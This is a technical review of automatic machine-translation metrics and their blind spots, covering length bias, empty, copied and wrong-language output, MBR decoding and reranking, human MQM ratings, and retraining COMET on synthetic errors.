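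Liu and colleagues found that correcting one kind of translation error can leave another. A check on the output language cut the share of wrong-language translations from 92.43 to 3.96 per cent. But on translations out of their test languages, spBLEU, a version of BLEU, was 12.38, below the untrained model's 15.73, although XCOMET had risen from 65.73 to 70.84. They attribute the drop to added content. They then added a third part, a word-alignment score that pairs words with similar meanings in the source and translation. It combines precision, which unpaired words in the translation lower, and recall, which unpaired source words lower. With this score included, spBLEU reached 18.11 and XCOMET was 70.25.

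Up to a point, as they gave more weight to word alignment, the spBLEU scores improved and the MetricX and XCOMET scores worsened. They chose the weight using spBLEU because the training might have inflated the learned metrics' scores. Human evaluators then compared the trained model with the original. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, the evaluators preferred the trained model in 42 per cent of cases and found no difference in 34 per cent. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51 and 39 per cent.

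## Preferences for length, copied source text and empty output

Translation models trained on learned metrics have shown some faults that affect the whole output, such as excessive length and text in the wrong language. A program can often detect these faults without knowing what the sentence means, by counting tokens or running a language detector, but metrics still give some of these outputs high scores. The oldest evidence of this concerns length and comes from metrics that don't use neural networks.

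### Length bias in MBR decoding

Beam search tends to produce translations that are too short. In *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, Müller and Sennrich (2021) tested whether MBR decoding does too. They trained models for several language pairs, drew 100 samples per sentence and decoded with ten utility functions: four versions of BLEU, four of chrF and two of METEOR, an older metric that also accepts synonyms.

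The versions of chrF differ in how they combine precision *P* (the share of the candidate's character sequences that also occur in the pseudo-reference) with recall *R* (the share of the pseudo-reference's sequences that also occur in the candidate):

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A β below 1 gives more weight to precision, and a β above 1 gives more weight to recall. Suppose one candidate leaves something out but adds nothing, so *P* is 1 and *R* is 0.8. Another covers everything but adds words, so *P* is 0.8 and *R* is 1. With β = 0.5, the shorter candidate scores 0.95 and the longer one 0.83. With β = 2, the shorter one scores 0.83 and the longer one 0.95.

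The chosen translations differed accordingly. The table gives their average length in tokens.

| Output | Danish–Esperanto | Azerbaijani–English | Belarusian–Russian | German–French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 11.91 | 15.54 | 8.41 | 20.19 |
| Single random samples | 11.73 | 15.15 | 8.29 | 19.99 |
| Beam search, length-normalized | 11.61 | 14.45 | 8.23 | 19.62 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 0.5 | 10.63 | 12.99 | 8.08 | 18.02 |
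| MBR with BLEU | 11.51 | 14.41 | 8.18 | 19.55 |
| MBR with METEOR | 12.23 | 15.29 | 8.26 | 20.38 |
| MBR with chrF, β = 2 | 12.50 | 15.88 | 8.31 | 20.89 |

Translations selected with chrF at β = 0.5 were 4 to 16 per cent shorter than the references. Those selected with BLEU, which also measures precision, were 3 to 7 per cent shorter, which is about the length of beam search output. The samples were only 1 to 3 per cent too short, so most of the shortening came from the metric. Müller and Sennrich write that the two recall-heavy metrics overestimate length, but in the table this holds for the recall-heavy version of chrF in three of the four language pairs and for METEOR in two.

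They also tried to remove the bias by scoring each pair of samples in both directions, which swaps precision and recall, and taking the harmonic mean. The chosen translations were still shorter than the references in all four language pairs. They don't explain this, but their account of rare words may apply here. A rare word appears in few samples, so it adds little to a candidate's agreement with the other samples, and the candidate may score better without it.

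### What happens to scores as a text gets longer

The length preference of BLEU or chrF follows from its formula, whereas that of a learned metric has to come from an experiment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, define the length bias of a QE metric as

$$\mathrm{Bias}(\hat\theta, l) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta(x, y)] - \theta$$

where θ̂(*x*, *y*) is the metric's score for the translation *y* of the source *x*, θ is the true quality according to human raters, and the average runs over all pairs of length *l*. If higher scores are better, a negative bias means that the metric underrates texts of that length. Zhang and colleagues did not need to know θ itself. They compared texts of different lengths but equal quality, so that any difference in average score is a difference in bias.

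For their passage test, Zhang and colleagues took the first five segments of documents in WMT24++, a collection of professional translations from English. Each segment is one or two sentences long. They scored the first segment alone, then the first two together, and so on up to all five, in ten target languages. A second professional had edited every translation, and Zhang and colleagues treat the edited versions as error-free. An unbiased metric would then give all five passages the same score.

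All six metrics gave lower scores to five segments than to one, in every language. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drop ranged across languages from 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 in QE mode and from 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi. The other four metrics used AutoMQM, which, like GEMBA-MQM, turns a language model's list of errors into a score. Their drops ranged from 1.7 points (a version of Gemini 2.0 fine-tuned for the task) to 13.5 (Qwen3-8B). One minor MQM error lowers the score by 4 points on this scale, so MetricX-24 penalized a correct passage as if it contained one or two minor errors. Its score fell for 80 per cent of the 472 documents.

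The translations may not be error-free. In two English–German studies by Freitag and colleagues, professional raters gave good human translations between 0.39 and 0.52 penalty points per segment. At that rate, four more segments would add 1.6 to 2.1 penalty points, or 6 to 8 points on the 100-point scale, which is about as much as MetricX-24 deducted. The edited WMT24++ translations probably contain fewer errors than that. Zhang and colleagues argue that the falls are far larger than occasional imperfections could cause. This is convincing for the 13.5-point fall but less so for the falls in the learned metrics.

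The penalty shrinks but doesn't disappear when MetricX-24 also has a reference, perhaps because the reference indicates how long a good translation should be. When Zhang and colleagues put a major error into the first segment, the MetricX-24 score changed less as correct segments were added after it. A minor error made little difference.

Such a penalty matters most when developers use a QE metric to filter training data, because a long, correct passage may fall below the threshold. We can infer little from it about reranking, where all the candidates translate the same source.

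### Equally good translations of different lengths

The relevant comparison for reranking is between a concise and a wordy translation of the same text. Zhang and colleagues took passages of 200 to 500 tokens from WMT24++, translated from and into English, and had a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, rephrase each human translation five times. They kept the two versions that reference-based MetricX scored best if the scores differed by 0.1 to 1 point. Two professional annotators per language pair then judged the remaining pairs of translations without knowing which version was meant to be shorter. The annotators rejected 92 of the 1,851 pairs, leaving 1,759 in which both considered the two versions equally good.

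The table shows how often each metric gave the shorter version the higher score, with ties counted as half. An unbiased metric would reach 50 per cent. The ranges are for the ten individual languages.

| Metric | From English, average | Range | Into English, average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 QE | 56.4 | 47.3–63.7 | 51.9 | 44.0–63.2 |
| CometKiwi | 50.4 | 41.8–57.5 | 60.4 | 50.0–75.7 |
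| XCOMET-XL | 52.4 | 42.4–59.3 | 53.5 | 46.3–68.1 |
| AutoMQM, Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 37.5–65.3 | 51.4 | 43.5–60.9 |
| AutoMQM, Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 42.4–54.9 | 48.9 | 42.5–56.0 |
| AutoMQM, Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.6 | 35.3–43.9 | 42.2 | 34.6–50.0 |

The three learned metrics slightly favour the shorter version, choosing it in 53 to 55 per cent of all 1,759 pairs, which is more than chance would readily produce. Each language and direction has only about 90 pairs, so a metric with no length preference would usually score between 40 and 60 per cent, and most of the variation between languages may be noise. For translation from English, for example, MetricX-24 scored 63.7 per cent for Arabic and 47.3 for German, while for translation into English it scored 58.5 and 63.2.

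Gemini-2.5-Flash is much more consistent. It gave the longer version the higher score more than half the time in 19 of the 20 combinations of language and direction, and exactly half the time in the other. The two smaller language models did so about half the time, but their results cover only the 731 and 940 pairs for which they returned output in a readable format. Unreadable output was more common with longer texts.

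CometKiwi has the clearest length preference of any learned metric, at 75.7 per cent for Japanese into English. The preference grows with the difference in length, from 61 per cent when the two versions differ by up to 20 tokens to all ten pairs when they differ by more than 60. For Korean into English, it rises similarly, from 55 to about 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues considered whether natural differences in translation length between languages explained these results, but found no consistent correlation.

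They did not rerank any candidates with these metrics, so it is unknown how much shorter the selected translations would be. A rough calculation suggests that selecting the highest-scoring candidate would amplify the preference for short translations. Suppose that half of 100 equally good candidates are short and half long, that the scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and that a short candidate beats a long one 56.4 per cent of the time. The highest-scoring candidate would then be short about 64 per cent of the time, or about 68 per cent with 1,000 candidates. This does not harm the reader if the candidates are equally good, but a metric might also score a slightly worse translation higher because it is shorter.

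CometKiwi prefers concise versions but usually notices missing content, and it ranked over 90 per cent of the omission pairs in ACES correctly. QE metrics also differ in their length preferences. In the ACES tests and in the genetic search, an older QE version of COMET often scored translations with unsupported additions higher. He and colleagues found an extreme case with its DA-trained version, which gave the correct translation of the Chinese whisky heading 2.84 but gave 5.60 to a version that continued with five invented rules, such as never drinking alone. In their training runs, outputs with implausible length ratios (a category that included repetition) could spread late, as text in the wrong language did. A developer therefore has to test each metric individually, preferably in the relevant language pair, to find out whether it favours shorter or longer translations.

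### The cause Zhang and colleagues propose

To explain why MetricX-24 penalizes long passages, Zhang and colleagues examined MQM ratings of WMT translations joined into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. Raters add up penalties over the whole text, so longer blocks are less likely to have a perfect score of 0. MetricX-24's predictions show the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues conclude that its training data had too few long, error-free examples, so it learned to treat length as a sign of errors.

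Experiments in *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) make this mechanism plausible for learned metrics in general. Removing the lowest-rated quarter of the English–German examples from COMET's training data raised the retrained metric's average score for the same English–German test translations from 0.770 to 0.790. The researchers also trained a version in which each translation began with the year of its ratings, and ratings had been higher for 2021 than for 2019. Changing only that label from 2019 to 2021 in the test data raised the average score from 0.737 to 0.749. COMET had evidently learned the typical rating of each group of examples it could recognize, and long texts form such a group.

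Zhang and colleagues tested their explanation by training a MetricX model to predict error density, which is the MQM penalty divided by the length of the segment:

$$\mathrm{Density}(\hat\theta, l) = \frac{\hat\theta(x,y)}{l}$$

In human ratings, density hardly depends on length, so length no longer helps the model predict the rating. After training, multiplying the predicted density by the length gives an ordinary penalty score. The distribution of predictions then became nearly the same for all block lengths, as it is for human ratings. In the passage test, normalization reduced the fall in scores, but only for passages of more than three segments.

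Agreement with human raters stayed within 1.5 points of the unnormalized model's on two standard measures. It was slightly higher on single sentences (87.76 against 86.89 on one measure) and slightly lower on blocks of up to 2,000 tokens (84.70 against 85.86), although one would hope for an improvement on long texts in particular.

The evidence for the cause is good for the passage test but does not extend to the preference for shorter paraphrases, because Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the paraphrase test with the normalized model. The method multiplies the predicted penalty per token by length, so it might even add a preference for shorter candidates. If *l* is the length of the translation and the model predicts 0.01 penalty points per token for both versions, a 200-token version gets 2.0 penalty points and a 240-token version gets 2.4.

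The paraphrase test was also used to rule out the possibility that the metric is too small to separate length from quality. The average preference for shorter translations from English was 51.6 per cent for the smallest MetricX-24 model, 53.8 for the middle one and 54.7 for the largest, so more capacity did not reduce the preference. But this result does not show whether a larger model would deduct less for long passages.

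### Empty output

Human raters following the Direct Assessment guidelines would give an empty translation 0 out of 100. BLEU also gives it 0, because it shares no words with the reference, but Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET does not. They scored a file of blank lines against WMT 2023 test sets and compared the average scores with those of a real online translation system and of random human-written sentences in the target language. Both metrics normally give scores between 0 and 1.

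| Metric and translation direction | Real translations | Empty lines | Random sentences | Random sentences, words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22, English to German | 0.837 | 0.335 | 0.373 | 0.244 |
| COMET-22, German to English | 0.855 | 0.353 | 0.334 | 0.264 |
| CometKiwi, English to German | 0.800 | 0.315 | 0.333 | 0.232 |
| CometKiwi, German to English | 0.794 | 0.537 | 0.447 | 0.307 |

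An empty translation scores about as well as a fluent sentence on another subject, and clearly better with CometKiwi from German to English. Both deserve a score close to 0 on the rating scale the metric was trained to predict, though one could argue that a reader is safer with no translation than with a fluent one unrelated to the source.

An empty line rarely scores higher than a real translation of the same sentence, which is the comparison that matters more for selection. Across eight translation directions and 12,861 sentences, this happened 21 times with COMET-22 and 25 times with CometKiwi. The highest rate was 8 in 550, or 1.45 per cent, for CometKiwi from German to English. In reranking, an empty candidate would have to beat every other candidate in the pool, so it should win even less often, unless the system can't produce a reasonable translation.

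Zouhar and colleagues attribute the scores to the training data, which probably contained no empty translations. Juraska and colleagues later added artificial ones to the training data of MetricX-24. COMET's score for an empty line also changes with the source sentence, although an empty line is equally useless for all of them, so part of the score is an estimate based on how difficult the source looks. That part affects comparisons between sentences but cancels out between candidates for the same sentence. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting the score of any empty translation to 0 before averaging and also checking the output with BLEU or chrF.

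### Text in the wrong language

An empty line at least loses a lot of points. A good translation into a closely related language may lose almost none. To measure this, Zouhar and colleagues took the same online system's translations of one set of English sentences into Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese and exchanged them. They scored the Russian translations, for instance, as if they were Ukrainian ones, with a Ukrainian reference. These are the average scores from COMET-22, which sees the reference:

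| Language of the translation | Russian requested | Ukrainian requested | Chinese requested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.655 |
| Ukrainian | 0.797 | 0.832 | 0.644 |
| Chinese | 0.536 | 0.540 | 0.862 |
| Random sentences in the requested language | 0.463 | 0.472 | 0.435 |
| Empty lines | 0.316 | 0.329 | 0.391 |

COMET-22 scores drop by 0.025 points on average when a translation is in Russian instead of the requested Ukrainian. Even a Chinese translation scores higher than a fluent Ukrainian sentence with a different meaning. COMET-22 evidently measures mainly whether the meaning matches, and the reference is its only input that specifies the target language.

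These figures help explain how wrong-language output could spread in training. If a Russian candidate loses only 0.025 points, slightly better word choice can make up the difference. In the ACES test, the text in the wrong language may have scored well simply because a person wrote it. Zouhar and colleagues used output from the same system in every language, which removes most of this advantage. They left CometKiwi out of the experiment because it uses no reference and so has no information about which language the user wanted. They recommend running a language detector and setting the score to 0 when the language is wrong.

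### Copied source text

A model that copies the source instead of translating it also produces text in the wrong language. Copying is a known problem for translation models trained on text from the web, where the "translation" in a training pair is sometimes just the source sentence. Müller and Sennrich deliberately replaced between 0.1 and 50 per cent of the translations in their training data with copies of the source. When about 10 per cent of the training examples were copies, around half of the beam search output was copied, compared with under 10 per cent of the MBR output. When between 5 and 25 per cent were copies, MBR decoding beat beam search by a wide margin, in one case (Arabic to German) by more than 10 BLEU points.

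MBR decoding avoided the copies because a copy shares few words with the other samples and so gets a low average score. Müller and Sennrich used chrF, which compares strings, and left learned metrics such as COMET for later work. A learned metric may score a German sentence and its English translation as similar because they have the same meaning, and then a copy would no longer be an outlier. In the control test by Amrhein and Sennrich, reference-based COMET still scored copies considerably lower, though the drop was much smaller from German to English than from English to German.

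A copy of the source is most likely to score well when the metric uses no reference. The QE version of COMET compares one vector for the source with one for the translation. For a copy, these are identical, which is a closer match than any real translation can achieve. The encoder receives no language label, so the comparison itself doesn't show that the copy is untranslated. The network could learn to penalize exact matches, but only if its training data contained enough of them with low ratings.

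*ACES* predicted that copies would mislead QE metrics for this reason. It describes a weak Swahili–English system that copied whole sentences, and it includes a test in which the incorrect translation is a copy of the source. In the 2022 results, reference-based metrics ranked most of the untranslated examples correctly, with about 87 per cent for COMET-20 and BLEURT and 77 per cent for COMET-22. QE metrics did worse, with 62 per cent for CometKiwi, 57 per cent for COMET-QE and only 27 per cent for UniTE without a reference. KG-BERTScore, another QE metric, also reached 27 per cent. It relies partly on matching the vectors of individual tokens, and every token in a copy has an identical match in the source. Yet it had the highest overall ACES score of any metric that year, because that score gives untranslated text little weight.

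These percentages support the designers' expectation, but they average the copied sentences with examples in which only a word or two remains untranslated, such as a German translation that renders the French for "voice actors" as "Doubling-Schauspielern". A metric that fails on half-translated words could therefore have the same average as one that fails on complete copies. The separate vectors also can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two models in CometKiwi processes the source and translation together, and the combined metric still did not do well.

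There is little evidence that metric-based selection chooses copies. Amrhein and Sennrich mention none among the translations they read, and they used a reference-based metric that penalizes copies. The closest evidence comes from the training runs of He and colleagues, who count copied source text as a wrong-language error without reporting it separately. These errors rose during training, but the increase might have included many copies or hardly any. The researchers' penalty for wrong-language output would catch most copies either way, since a copy is in the source language.

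## What human raters found in metric-selected translations

A program can detect an empty line or a copied sentence, but the most reliable way to catch a fluent translation with the wrong meaning is to have someone who reads both languages check it. Freitag and colleagues had translators mark the errors in metric-selected translations in 2022. Kovacs and colleagues did the same in 2024 with a much stronger translation system and got the opposite result.

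### BLEURT against beam search

Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 samples per sentence and hired nine professional translators to mark errors in the MBR output and in ordinary beam search output. The translators gave the output selected with BLEURT fewer penalty points in both directions, though the difference was significant only for English to German. The table compares the number of major errors in beam search output and in MBR output selected with BLEURT v0.2, for the error types that differed most.

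| Type of major error | English to German, beam search | English to German, MBR | German to English, beam search | German to English, MBR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology unsuited to the context | 151 | 98 | 7 | 6 |
| Mistranslation | 70 | 58 | 33 | 23 |
| Awkward style | 66 | 46 | 10 | 5 |
| Omission | 18 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

In translations into German, MBR decoding removed 96 of these 305 errors, and 73 of the 96 concerned terminology or style. Errors of meaning (mistranslations and omissions) also fell, from 88 to 65.

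In the same study, professional translators rated the outputs chosen by reranking the samples with two QE versions of COMET. These scored 4.05 and 3.44 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR decoding with BLEURT. Some of the reranked translations had crucial errors or were unrelated to the source. Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR decoding has a safety mechanism that QE reranking lacks, since an unrelated sample agrees with few other samples and so scores badly.

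That mechanism needs good samples. With a translation model a quarter of the size, MBR decoding scored slightly higher than beam search on BLEURT (70.5 versus 69.7), but translators rated its output lower (3.55 versus 4.31).

### Ratings for a stronger system

Kovacs and colleagues had raters mark MQM errors in 400 segments for each of six language pairs. They again sampled 128 translations per segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro, with five example translations in the prompt, and used greedy decoding as the baseline. The English to German and Chinese to English segments came from WMT 2023, and the segments for English to Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam came from FLORES, a multilingual test set. One rater scored all the versions of a given segment.

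Each language pair had three to five outputs, each selected by a single metric, for a total of 24 comparisons with greedy decoding. The metric's choices received more penalty points in 18 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in six of those. None of the remaining six comparisons showed a significant improvement.

The next table shows the two language pairs tested with the most metrics, followed by averages for the two metrics that Kovacs and colleagues tested on all six pairs. The figures are penalty points per segment, so lower is better.

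| Output | Accuracy | Fluency | Style, terminology and local conventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English to German** | | | | |
| Greedy decoding | 1.06 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 2.22 |
| MBR with MetricX | 1.24 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 2.38 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 1.62 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 2.74 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.12 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 2.07 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.42 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 2.32 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi-XXL | 1.53 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 2.96 |
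| **Chinese to English** | | | | |
| Greedy decoding | 1.72 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 2.56 |
| MBR with MetricX | 2.57 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 3.15 |
| MBR with XCOMET-XXL | 2.44 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 3.04 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 2.65 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 3.05 |
| Reranking with CometKiwi-XXL | 2.25 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 2.98 |
| **All six pairs** | | | | |
| Greedy decoding | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
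| MBR with MetricX | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.59 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 1.77 |

Kovacs and colleagues report that metric-selected translations were more fluent in languages with plenty of data and had fewer errors of style, terminology and local conventions, but were less accurate in most language pairs. The accuracy result is the firmest because accuracy penalties were higher than for greedy decoding in 20 of the 24 comparisons, including all ten in the table's first two blocks. Errors of style, terminology and local conventions fell in 19.

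The claim about fluency is weaker. All five metrics improved fluency in Chinese to English, but only two did so in English to German. In the four language pairs with less data, fluency penalties rose in 13 of 14 comparisons.

Whether selecting translations with a metric improves fluency depends partly on which errors count as fluency errors. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025), a paper on the trade-off between accurate and natural translation, counts style, terminology and local conventions as fluency. With that definition, selecting with a single metric improved fluency in nine of the ten English–German and Chinese–English comparisons, though the gain with MetricX into German was only 0.01 points.

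For Chinese to English, MBR decoding with MetricX reduced fluency and style errors by 0.26 points but increased accuracy errors by 0.85 points. The increase in accuracy errors is equivalent to one extra major error in about every six segments.

### Why the result changed after 2022

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that earlier gains came mainly from fluency and style, which modern language models already handle well. Fluency errors account for only 0.29 of the 1.52 penalty points for greedy decoding, so a metric has little left to improve there. Greedy output even received fewer penalty points than the human reference translations in five of the six pairs. (The paper says all six, but its own figures for Chinese to English are 2.42 for the reference and 2.56 for greedy decoding.)

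The error counts from 2022 only partly fit this account. Most of the improvement then was in terminology and style, but mistranslations and omissions also became rarer, whereas in 2024 accuracy got worse. Perhaps beam search with the older model made so many errors of meaning that a different sample was often better. If the greedy translation is usually accurate already, moving away from it is more likely to introduce an error than to remove one.

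They also considered whether the metrics were failing on unfamiliar kinds of text, since the WMT 2023 sets include speech transcripts and social media posts, but found no clear effect. In English–German news, the kind of text that dominates the metrics' training data, the translations selected with each of the five metrics had higher accuracy penalties than greedy decoding (0.96 to 2.14 points, against 0.65). In user reviews, all five sets of translations had lower penalties than greedy decoding. The 400 segments are spread across four kinds of text, so either difference may be partly chance.

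### A seller who had not shipped yet

One Chinese sentence in the study means "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." In the sentence before it, the buyer calls to ask whether the goods have shipped. The table shows what the seller says in five of the translations, with the rater's accuracy penalty and the metrics' scores for each. All five also say that the goods will or can go out in the afternoon. Lower scores are better for MetricX and MetricX-QE, while higher scores are better for the other three metrics.

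| Selected by | The seller says | Accuracy penalty | MetricX | MetricX-QE | XCOMET-XXL | CometKiwi-XXL | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | "not yet" | 0 | 0.659 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| MetricX and XCOMET-XXL | "they don't have it in stock yet" | 10 | 0.259 | 0.94 | 1.000 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| MetricX-QE | "he hadn't shipped it" | 0 | 0.438 | 0.49 | 0.997 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
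| CometKiwi-XXL | "it was not ready yet" | 0 | 0.264 | 0.67 | 0.998 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| COMET-22 | "not yet" | 0 | 0.981 | 1.06 | 0.998 | 0.86 | 0.76 |

The rater gave the out-of-stock translation 10 penalty points for accuracy, equal to two major errors. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL still rank the wrong translation first in the table's reference-based scores, which compare each version with the human reference rather than with the samples used in decoding.

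The two metrics agreed only narrowly. XCOMET-XXL scored all five versions between 0.997 and 1.000, and MetricX scored the wrong translation just 0.005 better than "it was not ready yet" on a 25-point scale. Neither metric penalised the error, so very small differences in score decided the choice.

The source doesn't state what has not yet happened, and the out-of-stock version invents a reason. The ACES tests for additions show the same split between metrics. MetricX-23 and XCOMET-XXL accept unsupported phrases more often than COMET-22 and CometKiwi do. In the seller example, CometKiwi-XXL gave the version with the invented reason its lowest score, and COMET-22 gave it its joint lowest. One sentence can't establish that the two results are connected, but a connection is a simpler explanation than any that depends on the samples.

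### Do shared mistakes explain the loss of accuracy?

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that part of the reason may be that MetricX does not use the source text in MBR decoding. If many samples contain the same fluent mistake, a candidate with that mistake scores higher.

Suppose that 70 of the 128 samples wrongly say the goods are out of stock, the other 58 do not, and the metric deducts *d* whenever two translations disagree on this. On average, the wrong candidate loses 0.45*d* and the correct one 0.55*d*, so the wrong one leads by about 0.09*d*. A metric that deducted more would widen the lead. With the wrong years that COMET let through, by contrast, most samples were right but the deduction was too small to matter. When most samples share a mistake, the error comes from the translation model, and even a metric with no blind spots would select it.

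If this were the main cause, QE metrics should do better, because they use the source. But averaged over the six pairs, reranking with MetricX-QE had a higher accuracy penalty (1.06) than MBR decoding with MetricX (0.98). Reranking did better for Swahili and Hausa (0.44 against 0.59 in both), about equally well for Chinese to English, and worse in the other three pairs. CometKiwi-XXL also did worse than greedy decoding on accuracy in both pairs where Kovacs and colleagues tested it. Combining the two methods, by using MetricX-QE to shortlist 32 candidates before MBR decoding with MetricX, didn't help much, with an accuracy penalty of 0.95.

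XCOMET-XXL takes the source as input as well as the reference, yet it selected the out-of-stock translation, and its selections had the highest accuracy penalty of any metric's for English to German.

Kovacs and colleagues also calculated how well each metric's scores agreed with the raters'. In five of the six pairs, MetricX agreed slightly better with the raters when it compared translations with the 128 samples than when it compared them with the human reference. One would expect the opposite if mistakes shared among the samples were misleading MetricX, although an average over 128 comparisons is also less noisy than a single comparison.

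Mistakes shared by most samples should often appear in the greedy baseline too, because the model assigns them high probability. In the seller example, however, the greedy translation is accurate. Shared mistakes may well explain some errors in MBR output, and counting how many of the 128 samples contain each selected error would show to what extent. They cannot explain the QE results, because reranking scores each sample separately and can select a translation with an error the metric overlooks even if no other sample contains that error. The training runs by Liu and colleagues exploited MetricX-24 in QE mode, which confirms that reading the source does not remove a metric's blind spots.

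### How far to trust the ratings

The human scores also contain errors. The WMT 2020 MQM scores reported in *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) are averages over three raters per segment, but Kovacs and colleagues had only one. Using the same rater for every version of a segment keeps a strict rater from penalizing one method more than another, but that rater's mistakes are not averaged out. In the seller example, the rater probably made such a mistake, giving no accuracy penalty to the version with "it was not ready yet" but 5 points to another that says "it is not yet ready".

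Raters can also overlook errors of meaning. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) compared standard MQM with a version in which raters see two translations side by side. For Chinese to English, the side-by-side raters marked more major accuracy errors. Raters using standard MQM had labeled some of these as terminology or style errors, but when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found that those raters had missed many of the accuracy errors entirely. For English to German, the proportions hardly changed. Whether an error is labeled as accuracy or style therefore depends partly on the rating procedure, and the MQM figures may understate the number of accuracy errors in Chinese to English, where metric selection did the most damage.

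The paper's significance tests do not establish the split between fluency and accuracy either, because they evidently apply only to the totals. The results table repeats the totals' significance marks beside each error type, so a fluency penalty of 0.30 appears to differ significantly from one of 0.29. The evidence for the split is that the accuracy result is consistent across metrics and languages, though the comparisons within a language pair are not independent because they share the same segments and greedy baseline.

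All the translations came from Gemini 1.0 Pro, which is now several generations old, and Kovacs and colleagues warn that other systems might give different results. The remedy they tested, combining several metrics in MBR decoding, lowered the accuracy penalty to about 0.70, so selecting translations by metric does not necessarily make accuracy worse.

Neural metrics can overrate translations that another metric selected. The raters judged the output of reranking with MetricX-QE worse than that of greedy decoding, but six neural metrics, including XCOMET-XXL and three versions of CometKiwi, scored it higher. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that the automatic ranking of that year's competition might likewise favour systems that use QE reranking or MBR decoding, and said that a human ranking would replace it.

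Studies of decoding still rely on metric scores. Garcia Gilabert and colleagues rerank with CometKiwi and evaluate with COMET-22, which they call a decoupled setup because the two metrics differ. COMET-22 is not among the six metrics that overrated the MetricX-QE output, so it may be more reliable than most. In Garcia Gilabert's experiments, about 40 per cent of sentences had yet to reach 95 per cent of their possible gain in COMET-22 score at 128 candidates, the number Kovacs and colleagues used. The 2024 ratings give reason to doubt that human raters would see the further gains as improvements.

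## What retraining and new versions of COMET repaired

After finding that COMET misses wrong numbers and names, Amrhein and Sennrich tried to repair it. They suspected that the WMT translations used to train COMET contain too few of these errors, so they created synthetic examples. The DA version's original training data held about 640,000 rated translations from 2017 to 2019. Whenever a translation between German and English contained a number or a name, they made a copy with one random edit, which added, deleted or substituted one character or replaced a whole number. They gave the copy the original's rating minus a fixed penalty. This produced about 61,000 new training examples.

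### Retraining on wrong numbers and names

They retrained COMET three times, with penalties of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on the scale of the normalized ratings, and then repeated the sensitivity analysis. The table gives the average fall in MBR score for each kind of error.

| Version of COMET | Number | Name | Random noun | One substituted digit, German to English | One substituted digit, English to German |
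|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (wmt20-comet-da) | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 | 0.028 | 0.015 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 | 0.152 | 0.129 |
| Retrained, penalty 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 | 0.305 | 0.264 |

The smallest penalty changed almost nothing. With the largest, an error in a number lowered the score ten times as much as before, and slightly more than an error in a noun. Of the number errors, a substituted digit still lowered the score least, about three quarters as much as a substituted letter in a noun.

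The training examples never replaced a whole name, so that edit tests whether the metric generalizes beyond the edits it was trained on. After retraining, the drop in score for a different name roughly doubled, to about 0.27 in both directions, while the drop for one-letter edits to names grew five- to tenfold. In five of six comparisons, the retrained metric deducts more for a misspelled name than for a different person's name, whereas the original correctly did the opposite.

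The appendix tables also show a side effect that Amrhein and Sennrich do not comment on: the retrained COMET lowers the score less when the source is left untranslated. The original COMET lowered it by 0.593 when the German source appeared in place of an English translation. The retrained version with the largest penalty lowers it by only 0.306, the same as for one wrong digit. In the other direction, the drop shrank from 1.449 to 0.852. Perhaps the retrained metric gives more weight to matching numbers and names, which are all correct in a copy of the source.

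Amrhein and Sennrich varied the share of synthetic data in training from 10 to 100 per cent. The gap separating numbers and names from nouns was smallest at 10 per cent and widened again with larger shares. They attributed the widening to having fewer undamaged examples for contrast.

### What the retrained metric chose

The same script as before counted the numbers and names in translations that MBR decoding chose with the retrained metric. These are the F1 scores in per cent:

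| Translation | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBR with wmt20-comet-da | 90.34 | 89.14 | 65.33 | 54.17 |
| MBR with retrained COMET, penalty 0.8 | 92.65 | 90.17 | 66.48 | 60.48 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.88 | 91.37 | 65.14 | 62.50 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.22 | 93.43 | 67.59 | 62.44 |
| Beam search | 95.91 | 95.73 | 71.55 | 70.03 |

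Amrhein and Sennrich conclude that the retrained COMET still cannot beat the string-based metrics. This holds for translations into German, but for translations into English it does better than chrF++ on numbers and BLEU on names, though by margins small enough that they could be noise.

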